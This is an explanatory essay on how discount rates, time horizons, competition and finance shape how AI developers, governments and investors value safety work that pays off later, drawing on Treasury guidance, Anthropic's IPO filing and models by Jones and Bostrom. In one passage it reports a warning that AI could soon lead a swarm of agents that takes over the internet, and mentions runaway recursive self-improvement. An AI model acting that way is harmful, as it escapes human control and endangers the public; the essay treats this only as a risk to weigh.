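# How AI developers and outside parties value safety commitments that pay off later

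## Delayed safety commitments and the arithmetic of discounting

A delayed safety commitment is a promise or investment that an AI developer makes now and whose safety benefit, or cost to the developer, comes later. OpenAI, Anthropic and the other companies that build the most capable AI models make such commitments in their research budgets and published safety policies, and legislators impose some on them. The outside parties are investors, governments, funders, rival companies and the public, who are affected by a developer's safety choices but do not make them. How much any of these actors will give up today for safety in a later year depends on how heavily they weigh later years, which economists express as a discount rate.

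A developer that moves faster than its own safety work may be short-sighted, as critics often say, or it may be patient but afraid of losing to a rival. Measures that correct impatience will do little to reduce that fear.

### What the delay falls on

Safety research is the clearest example of a delayed benefit. The developer pays salaries and uses compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run models) today, but the protection comes with later models. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models such research as a growing stock of knowledge, so that a month of work lowers the danger of every later model.

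A developer that pledges to pause at a danger threshold gives up almost nothing by announcing the pledge and may earn goodwill at once. The burden comes later, and only if a model reaches the threshold, when the developer has to stop while its rivals carry on. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, for example, Anthropic pledged to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities.

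Legislators can also delay the obligation itself. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties for providers of general-purpose models began only a year later. Such a gap gives companies time to prepare and to lobby for changes.

### Present value at a constant rate

The standard way to compare sums at different dates is to convert each into its present value:

PV = B / (1 + r)^t

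Here B is the benefit, t is the number of years until it arrives, and r is the annual discount rate. The fraction 1/(1 + r)^t is the discount factor for year t. Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, defines it as the most that one should give up today to gain one unit in year t.

A safety benefit of 100 that arrives in five years is worth 86 today at a discount rate of 3 percent, 62 at 10 percent, and 27 at 30 percent. If the work that produces it costs 40 now, an actor who discounts at 3 or 10 percent should do it and an actor who discounts at 30 percent should not, even if they agree on what the work will achieve. The break-even rate is about 20 percent.

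The two lower rates have counterparts in practice. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the British finance ministry, recommend 3 percent for ordinary public projects. Greenfield and Partnoy (2025), in *The Externality of Discounted Externalities*, put Boeing's cost of capital, a common basis for a company's discount rate, at about 10 percent. They ask what Boeing would have spent on precautions ten years before two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed, had it foreseen the cost and known that it would pay all of it. A loss of $10 million ten years away counts as $3.9 million today at 10 percent and $7.4 million at 3 percent. Full liability therefore does not align a company's decision with the public's, because the company discounts the future loss more heavily before comparing it with the cost of prevention.

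Discounting shrinks later costs as well as later benefits. To the actor discounting at 30 percent a year, safety research that yields benefits in five years looks like a poor investment, while a pledge to bear a cost of 100 in five years looks easy to make because that cost weighs only 27 today. An impatient developer should therefore be reluctant to fund such research but willing to promise future pauses, so its readiness to sign a pledge is weak evidence of patience.

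The formula also assumes that the discount rate r is the same for near and distant dates. But people often give extra weight to whatever is immediate, a pattern called present bias, which makes a promise harder to keep when it comes due.

### The parts of a discount rate

A single percentage can hide quite different reasons for caring less about a later benefit. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the guidance that British officials follow when they appraise public projects, builds a rate of 3.5 percent a year as follows:

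| Part of the rate | What it reflects | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference | Lateness alone | 0.5 |
| Catastrophic risk | Unpredictable shocks that appraisals normally leave out | 1.0 |
| Growing wealth | An extra pound does less for richer people | 2.0 |

The Treasury expects consumption per person to grow by 2 percent a year. To get the figure for growing wealth, it multiplies that rate by 1.0, its estimate of how quickly an extra unit of consumption loses value as people get richer. Without the allowance for catastrophe, the Treasury's formula is the Ramsey equation, r = δ + ηg, where r is the discount rate, δ is pure time preference, g is the growth rate and η is the multiplier.

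Growing wealth is a good reason to discount future money, but it doesn't make an extra year of life worth less. The Treasury therefore leaves the wealth component out of its discount rate for health effects, which is 1.5 percent. Much AI safety work aims to prevent deaths. A benefit of that kind five years from now keeps 93 percent of its value at the health rate, compared with 84 percent at the standard rate.

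The part of the discount rate that covers the chance that a benefit never arrives combines the most kinds of risk. Freeman and Groom observe that the Treasury's 1 percentage point for this part covers existential risk, individual mortality and obsolescence in unspecified amounts. They would move obsolescence from the rate to the estimate of the benefit. This method is more transparent for safety research. If a technique for inspecting models has an even chance of being useless in five years, an analyst can write down an expected benefit of 50 instead of 100, and others can dispute that figure. Accounting for the same doubt in the discount rate would add about 15 percentage points to the annual rate, which a reader would probably mistake for impatience.

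### Hazard as discounting

The discounting calculation accounts for catastrophe through the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. In Gan's example, a hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12 over a year, so the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent.

Suppose that a benefit B arrives at time t only if no catastrophe comes first. With a constant hazard λ, the chance of getting that far is e^(−λt). With continuous discounting at rate r, the discount factor is e^(−rt). The expected present value is the product:

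B × e^(−rt) × e^(−λt) = B × e^(−(r + λ)t)

The hazard adds to the discount rate and has the same effect as a higher rate. A hazard of 1 percent a month over five years leaves a 55 percent chance of reaching the date. The benefit of 100 then falls from 86 to 47 for the actor at 3 percent and from 62 to 34 for the actor at 10 percent. The actor at 10 percent would have given up 40 for the benefit before and now refuses, though it is no less patient. In a policy paper on the Treasury's discount rate, the UK government says more generally that a high allowance for catastrophe implies consuming relatively more in the near term.

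That lesson applies to a hazard that nobody can change, but safety work is supposed to reduce the hazard. If research cuts it from 1 to 0.5 percent a month, the chance of getting through five years rises from 55 to 74 percent, and every other benefit at that date gains about a third in expected value. An analyst who treats the hazard only as a reason to discount would therefore undervalue the work that reduces it.

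Freeman and Groom make a related correction for projects that pay off most when society is doing badly, such as pandemic preparedness and defences against the largest terrorist attacks. For these projects, they subtract half a point for risk instead of adding 1 point, which lowers the rate to 1.5 percent. They do not discuss AI, but safety work that limits the damage from an accident would have the same profile, unlike work that only makes ordinary products more reliable.

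### Why many philosophers reject only one part

The moral dispute, Greaves reports, is among theorists who disagree over whether the rate of pure time preference should be zero. The main argument for zero is impartiality, in that the value of curing someone's headache does not depend on which year it is. Another argument uses the case of Sarah, who could live in this century or the next. She would be slightly better off in the next, and no one else would be affected. The later life seems plainly better, yet a positive rate of pure time preference can rank it as worse.

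Defenders of a positive rate reply that morality lets people favour those close to them, including those close in time. They also point to the sacrifice that strict impartiality could require. The economist Kenneth Arrow calculated that, under some plausible assumptions, the present generation would have to save more than two thirds of its income for later people, who would probably be richer anyway. Critics answer that both points affect how much people must sacrifice but not how much a future benefit is worth.

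A philosopher can set pure time preference at zero, treating people as equally important whenever they live, and still discount future benefits. A benefit does less good if its recipients have become wealthier, and it may never arrive.

A survey by Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, found a median rate of pure time preference of 0.075 percent among 14 philosophers and 0.5 percent among 180 economists. But the philosophers' median for the whole long-run discount rate was 2.4 percent, slightly above the economists' 2.0. One philosopher thought it reasonable to include existential risk in the rate. The sample of philosophers is tiny, and about half of the 29 who responded gave no numbers, which Nesje and colleagues connect with the philosophers' discomfort with the framework. Tarsney similarly argues, in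 *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, that over the long spans of climate policy a discount rate is at best a poor proxy for the ethical considerations behind it.

The British Treasury includes 0.5 percentage points for pure time preference in its discount rate, but for projects that run beyond 50 years it asks officials to repeat the calculation without them. It cites the 2006 Stern Review on the economics of climate change, which found pure time preference indefensible where a decision moves wealth irreversibly from the future to the present. CETEx, a research centre in London, urged the Treasury to cut the 0.5 points to zero. Freeman and Groom would keep them, but concede that good evidence on social preferences is scarce.

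A developer's decisions about catastrophic risk resemble these public decisions more than private saving, because most of the people at risk are outside the company. But the dispute over the discount rate matters far less over five years than over a century. An extra half a percentage point a year reduces the present value of a benefit by 2.5 percent if it is five years away and by about 39 percent if it is a hundred years away. For most of the commitments that AI developers now make, a modest hazard rate or an early departure changes the value more than that half point does.

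### Discount rate and time horizon

An actor's time horizon is the date after which it gives consequences no weight, for example because it will no longer hold its post or its shares. An executive who leaves in year three, and cares only about what happens before then, gives a year-five benefit no weight at any discount rate. The table compares the effects of discounting and early departure on the value of a benefit of 100.

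| Discount rate | Value if it arrives in year 2 | Value if it arrives in year 5 | Year 5, with a hazard of 1% a month | Year 5, for an actor who leaves in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 94 | 86 | 47 | 0 |
| 10% | 83 | 62 | 34 | 0 |
| 30% | 59 | 27 | 15 | 0 |

A high discount rate makes a benefit worth gradually less the later it arrives, while a horizon makes any benefit that arrives after it worth nothing. An executive with a 3 percent rate and three years left will therefore pay more than an actor with a 30 percent rate for safety work that pays off in year two, but will pay nothing for work that pays off in year five. A stake that lasts beyond year three might persuade the executive to fund the later work, but cheaper capital would not.

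The contrast fades when the departure date is uncertain. Someone with a 20 percent chance of leaving each year has about a 33 percent chance of still being there after five years. At a 3 percent discount rate, the benefit of 100 is worth 28 to that person, almost the same as to a permanent actor who discounts at 30 percent.

This makes it hard to infer a developer's reasons from its conduct. Suppose that a developer turns down the chance to spend 40 now for a safety benefit of 100 in five years. It may discount at 30 percent a year, or it may discount at 10 percent and expect a fair chance of catastrophe before the benefit arrives. Its managers may expect to have left by then. Or it may value the benefit as highly as the public does and refuse because spending the 40 would let a rival get ahead.

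*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) illustrates how far competition could mislead an observer about developers' patience. In its model, three developers race, and each accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. Gan assumes that they discount at 0.25 percent a month, about 3 percent a year, which by itself would justify a threshold of 0.0025. Each developer counts only its own third of the danger that its speed adds, which triples the threshold to 0.0075. The contest for commercial leadership accounts for the rest of the threshold. Gan fitted the strength of that contest to an assumed racing speed, so the numbers describe a scenario rather than any actual company. An observer who attributed the whole threshold to impatience would infer a discount rate of 8.3 percent a month, about thirty times the rate in the model.

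## What sets an AI developer's discount rate and time horizon

The developers in Gan's model discount at about 3 percent a year, roughly the rate the British government applies to public projects. A real company's discount rate starts from the return its lenders and shareholders demand, which is higher than 3 percent, and managers may add a margin of their own.

### From the cost of capital to the hurdle rate

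The cost of capital is the average return that a company must offer to the people who finance it. The usual formula weights shareholders and lenders by how much each group supplies:

cost of capital = (E/V) × k_E + (D/V) × k_D × (1 − tax rate)

E is the value of the shares, D is the debt and V is their sum. k_E is the return shareholders expect, and k_D is the interest rate on the debt, which counts after tax because companies can deduct interest. For example, a company might get 90 percent of its capital from shareholders who expect 12 percent and the rest from lenders who charge 8.5 percent. With a tax rate of 21 percent, its cost of capital is about 11.5 percent.

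The 8.5 percent is roughly the yield on Anthropic's junior debt, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. On thezvi, he reviewed the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, and he gives the rating of the company's bonds as BB+, one notch below investment grade. Part of such a yield compensates lenders for the risk of default. Shareholders get paid only after lenders and normally expect a higher return, so Anthropic cannot raise money at a rate as low as the Treasury's 3.5 percent.

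Managers then choose a hurdle rate, the minimum expected return they require to approve a project. In a survey by the Association for Financial Professionals, most organisations used their cost of capital as the baseline, and others added buffers for execution risk and market uncertainty (*Calibrate Your Hurdle Rate with the Latest Research on Cost of Capital*, 2026). If the company above adds 3.5 percentage points to reach a hurdle rate of 15 percent, the present value of a safety benefit worth 100 in five years falls from 58 to 50.

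In textbook theory, a company's discount rate moves one for one with its cost of capital. Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Corporate Discount Rates*, tested this with a hand-collected database of statements managers made to investors in conference calls, covering 19 years and several countries. When a company's cost of capital changes by 1 percentage point, it adjusts its discount rate by only 0.25 points on average, according to *Firms’ Discount Rates and Investment*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. The adjustment is close to zero over one or two years and reaches about 0.6 points after twelve years or more. Gormsen and Huber argue that the growing gap between the two rates can account for "missing investment", the puzzle of why companies have invested less than expected given the low cost of capital.

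If AI developers behave like the companies in the database, cheaper capital will not soon make them more patient. A developer whose cost of capital fell by 4 percentage points after a stock market listing would lower its hurdle rate by about 1 point, and by almost nothing in the first two years. The companies in the database may be a poor guide to a developer whose revenue grows more than tenfold in a year. But the finding weakens the case for using cheaper finance to make developers less hasty, even where impatience is the cause of their haste.

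Gormsen and Huber also report that most companies use a single discount rate for all their projects. This puts safety work at a disadvantage, because a company with a single rate requires the same return from research that limits the damage of an accident as from a new data centre. Freeman and Groom would discount projects that pay off in bad times at a lower rate than ordinary ones.

### What venture investors require

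Young companies face much higher discount rates. Greenfield and Partnoy give 30 to 70 percent as the typical range for venture capitalists, and 50 to 70 percent for companies at the start-up stage. A benefit of 100 in five years is worth 13 today at a 50 percent rate and 7 at 70 percent.

Much of such a rate reflects the chance of failure. Suppose that an investor wants to earn 15 percent a year on average from a group of start-ups, and that each has a 20 percent chance of failing in any year and returning nothing. The survivors must then return r, where

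(1 − 0.20) × (1 + r) = 1.15

so r is about 44 percent. An investor who asks a start-up for 44 percent may thus be no more impatient than one who asks a safe company for 15.

The failure allowance suits the start-up's profits, which end if the company does, better than it suits safety research. If a bankrupt developer had published a method for inspecting models, its rivals could still use the method and the public would still benefit. From the company's side, however, it makes no difference what others gain after its bankruptcy or what liabilities go unpaid.

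### Discounted externalities

An externality is a harm or benefit of a decision that falls on someone other than the decision-maker. The standard remedy is to make the company pay for the harm. But because the company discounts that future payment at its own higher rate, it still takes too little precaution. Greenfield and Partnoy call this remaining shortfall the externality of discounted externalities.

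Their main calculation uses the 346 people who died in the two 737 MAX crashes. They value each life at $10 million, in line with American regulatory practice, and discount the loss over ten years. At 7 percent, a rate they consider conservative for a company, the loss has a present value of about $1.7 billion, which is the most Boeing would spend to prevent it. At a social rate of 1 percent, the present value is about $3.1 billion, which is the most society would want Boeing to spend. To close the gap, they propose that juries add a "kicker" to damages. If a company faced a judgment of about $17 million, instead of $10 million, for a life lost ten years from now, it would take as much care today as society wants.

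They apply the same reasoning to the start-ups that pioneered rental electric scooters. A $10 million judgment due in five years has a present cost of a little over $7 million for a mature company that discounts at 7 percent, but only $2.7 million for a start-up that discounts at 30 percent. They infer that start-ups will tend to supply the riskier products, since future damages deter them less. For AI, this would mean that Google, which can fund its models from an established business, has more reason to fear a later lawsuit than OpenAI or Anthropic had in their early years.

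The size of the effect depends heavily on the social rate. Greenfield and Partnoy note that the US Office of Management and Budget has set a base rate of 7 percent for public investments and regulation, and at that rate the Boeing gap disappears. Economists who favour a high social rate argue that money spent on precautions could otherwise go into investments that earn 7 percent and make everyone richer. The counterargument is that deaths are not like lost income. At the British Treasury's 1.5 percent rate for health effects, the loss is worth about $3 billion, and most of the gap remains.

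Another objection comes from finance theory, which holds that a company should discount each cost according to that cost's own risk. Accident damages have little to do with the stock market, so the proper rate for them may be well below the company's average. A careful finance department would use that lower rate and see a smaller gap. However, Gormsen and Huber's evidence that most companies use a single rate supports Greenfield and Partnoy's description of what companies do in practice.

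For frontier AI, the larger problem with the argument is that it assumes the developer would pay for all the harm it causes. Anthropic was worth around $2 trillion after its first day of trading (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). If one of its models caused $10 trillion of damage, its shareholders could lose at most a fifth of that sum. Discounting has little effect when the harm is close. Using a rate of 7 percent instead of 1 percent reduces the weight of a loss by 11 percent over two years, compared with 44 percent over ten. For an established developer facing a catastrophe within a few years, the harm it would never pay for therefore matters far more than its discount rate. At a venture rate of 30 percent, the two-year reduction is about 40 percent, so the argument is stronger for a young company.

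### Compute contracts and the need for cash

A company with a low discount rate can still need money soon if it has large bills to pay. Frontier developers book computing capacity years ahead, before they know how much their customers will use. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* cites a New York Times tally of the October filing, in which Anthropic's agreements for computing power, chips and data centres total up to $807 billion over the coming decade. Some of these agreements are conditional, so the final cost could be lower.

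Anthropic's computing agreements differ widely in how quickly payment is due. Anthropic has to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, or about $11 billion a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. It also agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion into 2029 to SpaceXAI, a rival developer that rents out part of its capacity. From about December 2026, that contract should cost $3.1 billion a month, more than half of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter. A Wall Street Journal report quoted on thezvi describes most of the cloud agreements as noncancelable. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft "regardless of actual usage".

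By November the total had grown. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts purchases and leases at $895.4 billion, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts them at $900.9 billion, with about half due through 2030. That half averages more than $100 billion a year, while annualized third-quarter revenue was about $68 billion.

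Whether such contracts shorten a developer's horizon depends on how much cash it has. If Anthropic must pay for an hour of computing anyway, using it for safety research adds no expense, but the company can't use the same hour to train a model or serve a customer. A rational company with ample funds would ignore the fixed bill and compare only these uses. A company that might run out of money has to consider the bill, because next year's revenue may decide whether it survives long enough to receive any later benefit.

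Anthropic could currently pay for a pause of several months. The Tech Portal reports that it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, almost twice the payments due within a year. The share sale brought in about $79 billion more, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Towards 2030 the company will need much higher revenue or new capital, and investors may be less willing to fund a company that has stopped releasing models. The contracts therefore make a promise to pause in 2029 harder to keep than a promise to pause now.

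The Indian Express also reports, citing the October filing, that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns while it was struggling to meet demand. Its fixed costs did not rule out a delay, but one episode isn't enough to establish how long a delay the company would accept.

A developer that heavily discounts the future can promise payments in the 2030s as easily as it can promise a later pause, so signing ten-year contracts doesn't prove that it takes a long view.

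### Shareholdings, founders and the public-benefit purpose

A company's decision-makers may have shorter horizons than the company. The Tech Portal reports that most existing holders of Anthropic shares have to wait up to 180 days after the listing to sell, and the co-founders and holders of more than 0.5 percent up to 365 days, but other employees could sell as much as 10 percent of their shares on the first day. An employee who cares only about the proceeds and plans to sell everything after six months has a six-month horizon.

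Buyers of an employee's shares can lengthen that employee's time horizon. If they expect neglected safety work to damage the company in year three, they will pay less for the shares in month six, and the employee who sells then will bear part of the loss. This requires buyers to know how much safety work the company is doing. It also requires the damage to fall on the company, because harm to everyone else does not lower the share price.

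The founders jointly hold 50.1 percent of the votes, so shareholders who want quick returns can't outvote them. The founders have this protection whether or not they are patient themselves.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form for companies that pledge to balance shareholders' interests with the public good. OpenAI is one too. Directors of such a company can legally value a later safety benefit as the public would, even at some cost to profit. But the arrangements leave Anthropic wide leeway to decide how it measures its benefit to society, according to experts in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when public benefit "becomes costly". In the October prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that "we cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose", as quoted in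 the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and deployment and not to bend to business pressure, Hindustan Times reports. The promise was easy to make when the company had just raised record sums. Writing on thezvi, Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a narrower commitment, in which Anthropic will admit outside evaluators even if other developers don't, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. If he is right, the main reason Anthropic won't slow down is competition from its rivals, and a lower discount rate would not change that.

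### When developers believe that transformative AI is near

In September 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the internet, according to KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). A developer who believes this expects safety work to pay off soon. At a discount rate of 30 percent, moving a benefit of 100 from year five to year one raises its present value from 27 to 77. The earlier date also gives an executive who will leave in year three a reason to count a benefit they would otherwise have ignored.

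The prize for leading moves closer too. Suppose that a developer can either race for a commercial prize P or take care and secure a safety benefit B, and that either would arrive with transformative AI in year T. It takes care if

B / (1 + r)^T > P / (1 + r)^T

The discount factor is the same on both sides and cancels, leaving B > P. The choice then depends on how much of the safety benefit the developer counts as its own and how much it would lose by coming second, not on how patient it is.

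The discount rate matters again if safety pays off later than leadership. With a lag of g years, the developer takes care only if B > P × (1 + r)^g. At a discount rate of 30 percent, B must be more than 1.3 times P if the lag is one year and more than 3.7 times P if it is five years. At 10 percent, the multiples are 1.1 and 1.6. The discount rate can therefore explain less of a developer's haste when the developer expects the danger and the prize to arrive close together.

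In its October prospectus, Anthropic described the risks of both developing AI quickly and holding back. It acknowledged that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. This could happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors. Mowshowitz, on thezvi, identifies this process as the core of Anthropic's business plan and reports the company's claim that it will lose to rivals without it.

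Expecting a system to arrive soon also changes which safety work is worth doing. Research that needs five years to mature is useless for a system that arrives in two, even if the developer is patient. That expectation therefore favours quick tests and controls over basic research, and it makes extra time more valuable. Moran quotes Amodei as writing in September that "an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

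### What a spending share reveals

Developers publish little that outsiders could use to measure how they value safety benefits that arrive later. A draft of Anthropic's prospectus that Reuters reviewed in September 2026 gave no amount for spending on safety research and described the returns on safety investments as unclear, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. If managers can't estimate a project's return, they have no figure to discount, so it hardly matters whether they choose a 10 or a 30 percent hurdle rate.

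The Indian Express reports that Anthropic stated two shares of compute in a blog post. The closest equivalent from another developer is OpenAI's 2023 promise.

| Developer | Share for safety | Share of what | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6% | Compute for AI research and development | A sample week in July 2026 |
| Anthropic | 12% | Compute for AI-driven research and development | The same week |
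| OpenAI | 20% | Compute secured by July 2023 | Promised over four years |

The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that OpenAI values safety three times as much as Anthropic. OpenAI's figure was a promise about a fixed stock of compute, which becomes a smaller part of the total as the company buys more. Anthropic's figure is its own account of one week's use, and it leaves out the compute that serves customers. Companies may also define safety work differently, for example by including work that makes a product more reliable. And some safety research needs skilled people more than chips.

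Even a perfectly measured share has several possible causes. Let s be the share of research compute that goes to safety, S the present value that the developer puts on safety progress, and C the value that it puts on more capable models. If each kind of research has diminishing returns of a simple logarithmic form, the developer maximises S × ln(s) + C × ln(1 − s), and its best choice is

s = S / (S + C)

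Suppose a developer has a discount rate of 10 percent, expects safety work to bring benefits in three years and capability work to bring them immediately, and chooses a share of 6 percent. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Best share for safety |
|---|---|
| None | 6.0% |
| Discount rate rises to 30% | 3.7% |
| Developer counts half as much of the safety benefit | 3.1% |
| Capability progress becomes twice as valuable, for example because a rival is close | 3.1% |
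| Safety work pays off in one year instead of three | 7.2% |

Ignoring half of the benefit to others reduces the share by exactly as much as doubling the prize does, and either change reduces it more than tripling the discount rate. An outsider who sees a share of 3 percent can't tell which of these has happened. The numbers are illustrative, but outsiders would face the same difficulty with other numbers.

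Changes in the share over time would be more informative, provided the company kept its definitions constant. If the share fell in the weeks after a rival released a stronger model, while the cost of capital stayed the same, competition would be the more likely cause. If it rose slowly in the years after a listing made capital cheaper, the discount rate would be more likely. Hurdle rates may also become public, since Anthropic is now a listed company and Gormsen and Huber found the hurdle rates they studied in listed companies' calls with investors.

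## How investors, governments, funders and the public weigh later safety

Most outside parties are not competing to build the most capable model, so competition distorts their choices less than a developer's, and their discount rates and time horizons are easier to infer. But an outside party may do little about a later danger because it does not believe the danger is real, and greater patience would not change that.

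### What society should spend

American regulators typically value a life at $10 million, so removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person exposed to it. That is more than a year's output per person in the United States (about $85,000). *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from this calculation. The $100,000 covers decades of remaining life, so nobody would have to pay it in one year. Spread over twenty years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6 percent of output per person.

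This assumes that the money would remove the whole risk. Jones drops that assumption in a model where one person, standing for everyone, divides an income y between consumption c and safety spending x. Extinction either happens at the end of a period of about ten years or doesn't happen at all. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − p(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption, p(x) is the probability of extinction after spending x, β is the discount factor for the period, and V is the value of life afterwards. Spending is at its best level when another dollar does as much good in safety as in consumption:

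u′(c) = −p′(x) × β × V

The left side is the gain from one more dollar of consumption. On the right, −p′(x) is the fall in risk from one more dollar of safety spending. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, the condition becomes

s / (1 − s) = ε × p × L

where ε is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, and L is the discounted value of remaining life, measured in years of consumption. A life worth $10 million and consumption of $56,000 a year make L about 180. With cautious guesses of 0.01 for ε and 1 percent for p, the best share is about 1.8 percent of income.

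Jones's full calibration gives a much larger figure. It starts with a 1 percent risk and assumes that spending could remove at most half of it, and that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. With a discount rate of about 1 percent a year, society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67 percent. The table shows the results with one assumption changed at a time.

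| Change | Best spending, percent of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| Initial risk is 0.5 percent | 8.3 |
| Money could remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP eliminates only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| The danger is 5 years away | 16.9 |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2 |
| A future population as large as today's also counts | 29.5 |

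Only the last row gives future generations any weight. The case for large spending does not depend on them, because the lives of people already alive are enough to support it.

The weak point is that nobody has measured how effective the spending is. Jones drew the uncertain values at random 10 million times from wide ranges. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1 percent, and it was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the draws. But in a third of the draws it was zero, mostly because the danger was small and money did little to reduce it.

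Jones does not vary the discount rate. The next table uses his equation to show its effect, keeping the value of a life at $10 million and his other baseline assumptions unchanged.

| Discount rate per year | Best spending, percent of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8 |
| 3% | 13.7 |
| 7% | 9.6 |
| 10% | 6.6 |
| 15% | 1.6 |
| 30% | 0 |

The best share falls to zero at a discount rate of about 17 percent. Governments normally use lower rates, so a government that accepted the other assumptions could not justify inaction by discounting. A venture investor could, because venture investors use rates well above 17 percent.

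### Accepting risk for growth

In an earlier article, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones asked how much extinction risk people should accept for AI that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Jones also reports that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI lowers ordinary death rates.

The 2025 paper's assumptions help explain this. If 40 remaining years of life are worth 180 years of consumption, a year of life is worth about 4.5 times what a person consumes in it. With the paper's utility function, even unlimited wealth would raise the value of that year by only 22 percent, so a person should accept at most an 18 percent risk of death to get that wealth. Doubling the remaining lifespan would double the value of life and justify a risk of up to 50 percent. If extra consumption lost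 its value more slowly, wealth alone could justify larger risks.

The two papers are compatible because the first examines whether the gamble is worth taking, while the second assumes that developers will build the technology anyway.

### People now alive

Bostrom (2026) also bases his argument on longer lives in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which considers when to launch AI that far exceeds human abilities. He considers only people alive today and compares them to a patient whose heart disease will be fatal without a risky bypass operation. The patient can delay surgery in the hope of finding a better surgeon, but may die while waiting. Humanity can likewise delay superintelligence to make it safer, but about 170,000 people die every day in the meantime.

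In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching immediately is better than never launching if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the probability that the launch kills everyone. The condition holds for any x below about 97 percent. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 percent.

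Bostrom then lets the risk decline with safety work. Let m₀ be the annual death rate before the launch (2.5 percent), m₁ the rate after a success (0.07 percent), k the rate at which safety work reduces the risk, and ρ the rate of pure time preference. His formula for the best launch date implies that people should wait until the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k + ρ)

If safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, this threshold is 19 percent without discounting and 15 percent at a discount rate of 3 percent. Discounting makes people wait longer because most of the gain from a successful launch would come centuries later, so an impatient person gives it little weight, while a failed launch would take away the next few decades of that person's life.

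The effect can reverse if superintelligence also makes life better, because an impatient person wants the improvement soon. The table gives the best delay for an initial risk of 50 percent that falls by 10 percent a year.

| Discount rate per year | Life is as good after the launch as before | Life is twice as good after the launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4 years | 9.2 years |
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years |
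| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years |

When safety work halves the risk every year, the discount rate hardly matters. If lives are equally good, the best delay is then about four years at all these rates. An observer therefore can't tell from haste alone whether someone who wants superintelligence quickly is impatient for a better life or cares a great deal about the distant future.

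Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once researchers can study a system that is ready to launch. He therefore favours reaching that point quickly and then pausing, often for months or a few years, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". People would still disagree about when to launch, because those who are old or ill have less time to wait and should generally prefer an earlier date than those who are young and comfortable.

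Bostrom and Jones reach very different answers, although neither relies on future generations. At an initial risk of 1 percent, Jones would spend 15.8 percent of GDP on safety, while Bostrom would launch at once unless safety work were exceptionally fast. They differ because Jones assumes society can buy safety without changing the launch date, whereas Bostrom assumes safety work delays the launch and counts the people who die during the delay.

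Bostrom's model probably overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes that 2.5 percent of the world's population dies each year, but at 170,000 deaths a day the actual figure is about 0.75 percent. Using that figure lowers the threshold for launching from 19 to about 6 percent without discounting. The figure is too low for long delays, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but it strengthens the case for waiting a year or two.

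### Replies to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that the paper leaves out future generations, whom he and many others care about. He also doubts that its measure of well-being matches what living people want. He suspects most people would refuse even a 1 percent risk of extinction in exchange for a very long life. He thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a condition the paper does not mention.

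In the comments on the forum copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic argues that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replies that he would not endorse concern for existing people as a view on its own, but treats it as one part of a more complex morality. He thinks its implications are worth knowing whoever makes the decision.

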